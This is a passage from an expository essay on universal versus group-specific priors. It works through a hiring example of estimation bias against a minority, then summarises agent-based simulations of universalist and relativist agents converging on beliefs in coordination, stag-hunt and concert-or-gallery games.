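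The opposite objection is that a supposedly universal prior often describes the majority. Suppose the committee has learned its "human" norm from 90 valley people and 10 townspeople, whose weights average 0.22. Using this norm, it estimates the townsman's weight at 0.165 and gives him the job. It then chooses between rewarding him with extra pay and with leave to visit his family. It gives leave only to people with an estimated weight above 0.25, so he gets the pay. But 57% of townsmen with his record have a weight above 0.25, so leave would probably have suited him better. Under the town's norm, the committee would have denied him the job, but anyone who did hire him would have offered him leave.

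After one reading per person, the committee's estimates are systematically off: too low by 0.098 on average for townspeople, who are the minority, and too high by 0.011 for valley people. The minority's average error is about nine times the majority's, even though the committee applies the same prior to everybody and may consider this equal treatment. If it learned from equal numbers of townspeople and valley people, the average error would be 0.05 for each group, still in opposite directions.

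Even with the lopsided norm, observing a second past choice per person also reduces the expected squared error for townspeople, to 0.0165. This is slightly below the error from using the correct town norm and one past choice. The two charges therefore conflict mainly when the observer knows almost nothing about the individual and cannot learn more.

### Populations that follow the majority

An observer who pulls a minority's weights towards a majority norm treats part of the difference as noise. *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds* (Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, 2021) suggests that universalists tend to treat minority opinions as noise too. If a question has only one correct answer and 75% of people give the same answer, the other 25% are probably wrong. A relativist can accept that both sides are right. Sytsma and colleagues simulated how this difference between universalists and relativists affects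 a whole population.

Each simulation has 1,000 agents, who accept or reject some claim and are either universalists or relativists about it. At each step, 1% of the agents look at the beliefs of a random 1% of the population and update their impression of the consensus. A universalist adopts a belief if she thinks at least 70% of people hold it, but becomes a relativist if neither side seems to reach 55%. A relativist keeps her belief whatever the majority thinks, but becomes a universalist if one side seems to reach 95%.

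When everyone started as a universalist, the population quickly came to agree unless almost exactly half accepted the claim at the start. When everyone started as a relativist, the population reached agreement within 250,000 steps only if fewer than 32% or more than 64% accepted the claim at the start. Universalists can agree even when the initial majority is well below 70%, partly because each agent sees only a small sample. In a population split 60 to 40, an agent who looks at ten people has a 38% chance of seeing at least seven on the larger side and a 5% chance of seeing at least seven on the smaller side. More agents therefore switch to the larger side than away from it, and the majority grows.

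The direction of this result is built into the rules, since relativists never copy a majority directly. Sytsma and colleagues say they expected it, and that whether real people behave this way is an open question. The simulations are more informative about how large universalism's effects are and how they differ between situations.

In one set of simulations, pairs of agents greet each other, and each agent gets a point if both bow or both wave. Pairs match 52% of the time in a population split 60 to 40, and always match once everyone agrees. Populations that lean towards universalism therefore score more points in total. To get this benefit, people only need to believe that there is one right answer for those they deal with, not for all of humanity, so the result is no reason to extend a local norm to outsiders.

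Agreement can also make a population worse off. If two friends are bringing snacks and need both chips and dip, a population that agrees on chips does worse than a divided one. In another game, hunters get 1 each if they all hunt hares. If 60% hunt hares and the rest hunt stags, hare hunters average 1.8 and stag hunters 0.8, or 1.4 overall. When most people hunt hares to begin with, universalism leads everyone to hunt hares sooner than relativism does, although the slower decline under relativism mostly benefits the hare hunters at the stag hunters' expense.

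Universalism raises the total payoff in a game between 500 musicians and 500 sculptors, but it also makes the inequality between them permanent. If a musician and a sculptor both go to a concert, the musician gets 2 points and the sculptor gets 1. If they both go to a gallery, these payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, they get nothing. Whichever option the population settles on favours one group from then on. If both groups are evenly divided between the two options at the start, a musician and a sculptor who meet each average 0.75 points. Once everyone chooses the concert, the musician gets 2 and the sculptor gets 1. The sculptors are better off than before but may still resent always getting half as much as the musicians. They can't respond to the inequality because the agents never learn from their payoffs.

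Universalism can also eliminate minority views. Sytsma and colleagues ran simulations in which only 10% or 20% of agents initially accepted the claim, all agents began as relativists, and agents became relativists more readily than before. In some of these, each agent had a fixed personal preference for her original belief and returned to it whenever she became a relativist. The minority view survived when agents had these preferences and became relativists readily enough. Sytsma and colleagues see this as a reason to allow some relativism even about morality, where agreement is often valuable, because civil rights movements begin as small minorities and need time to persuade everyone else.
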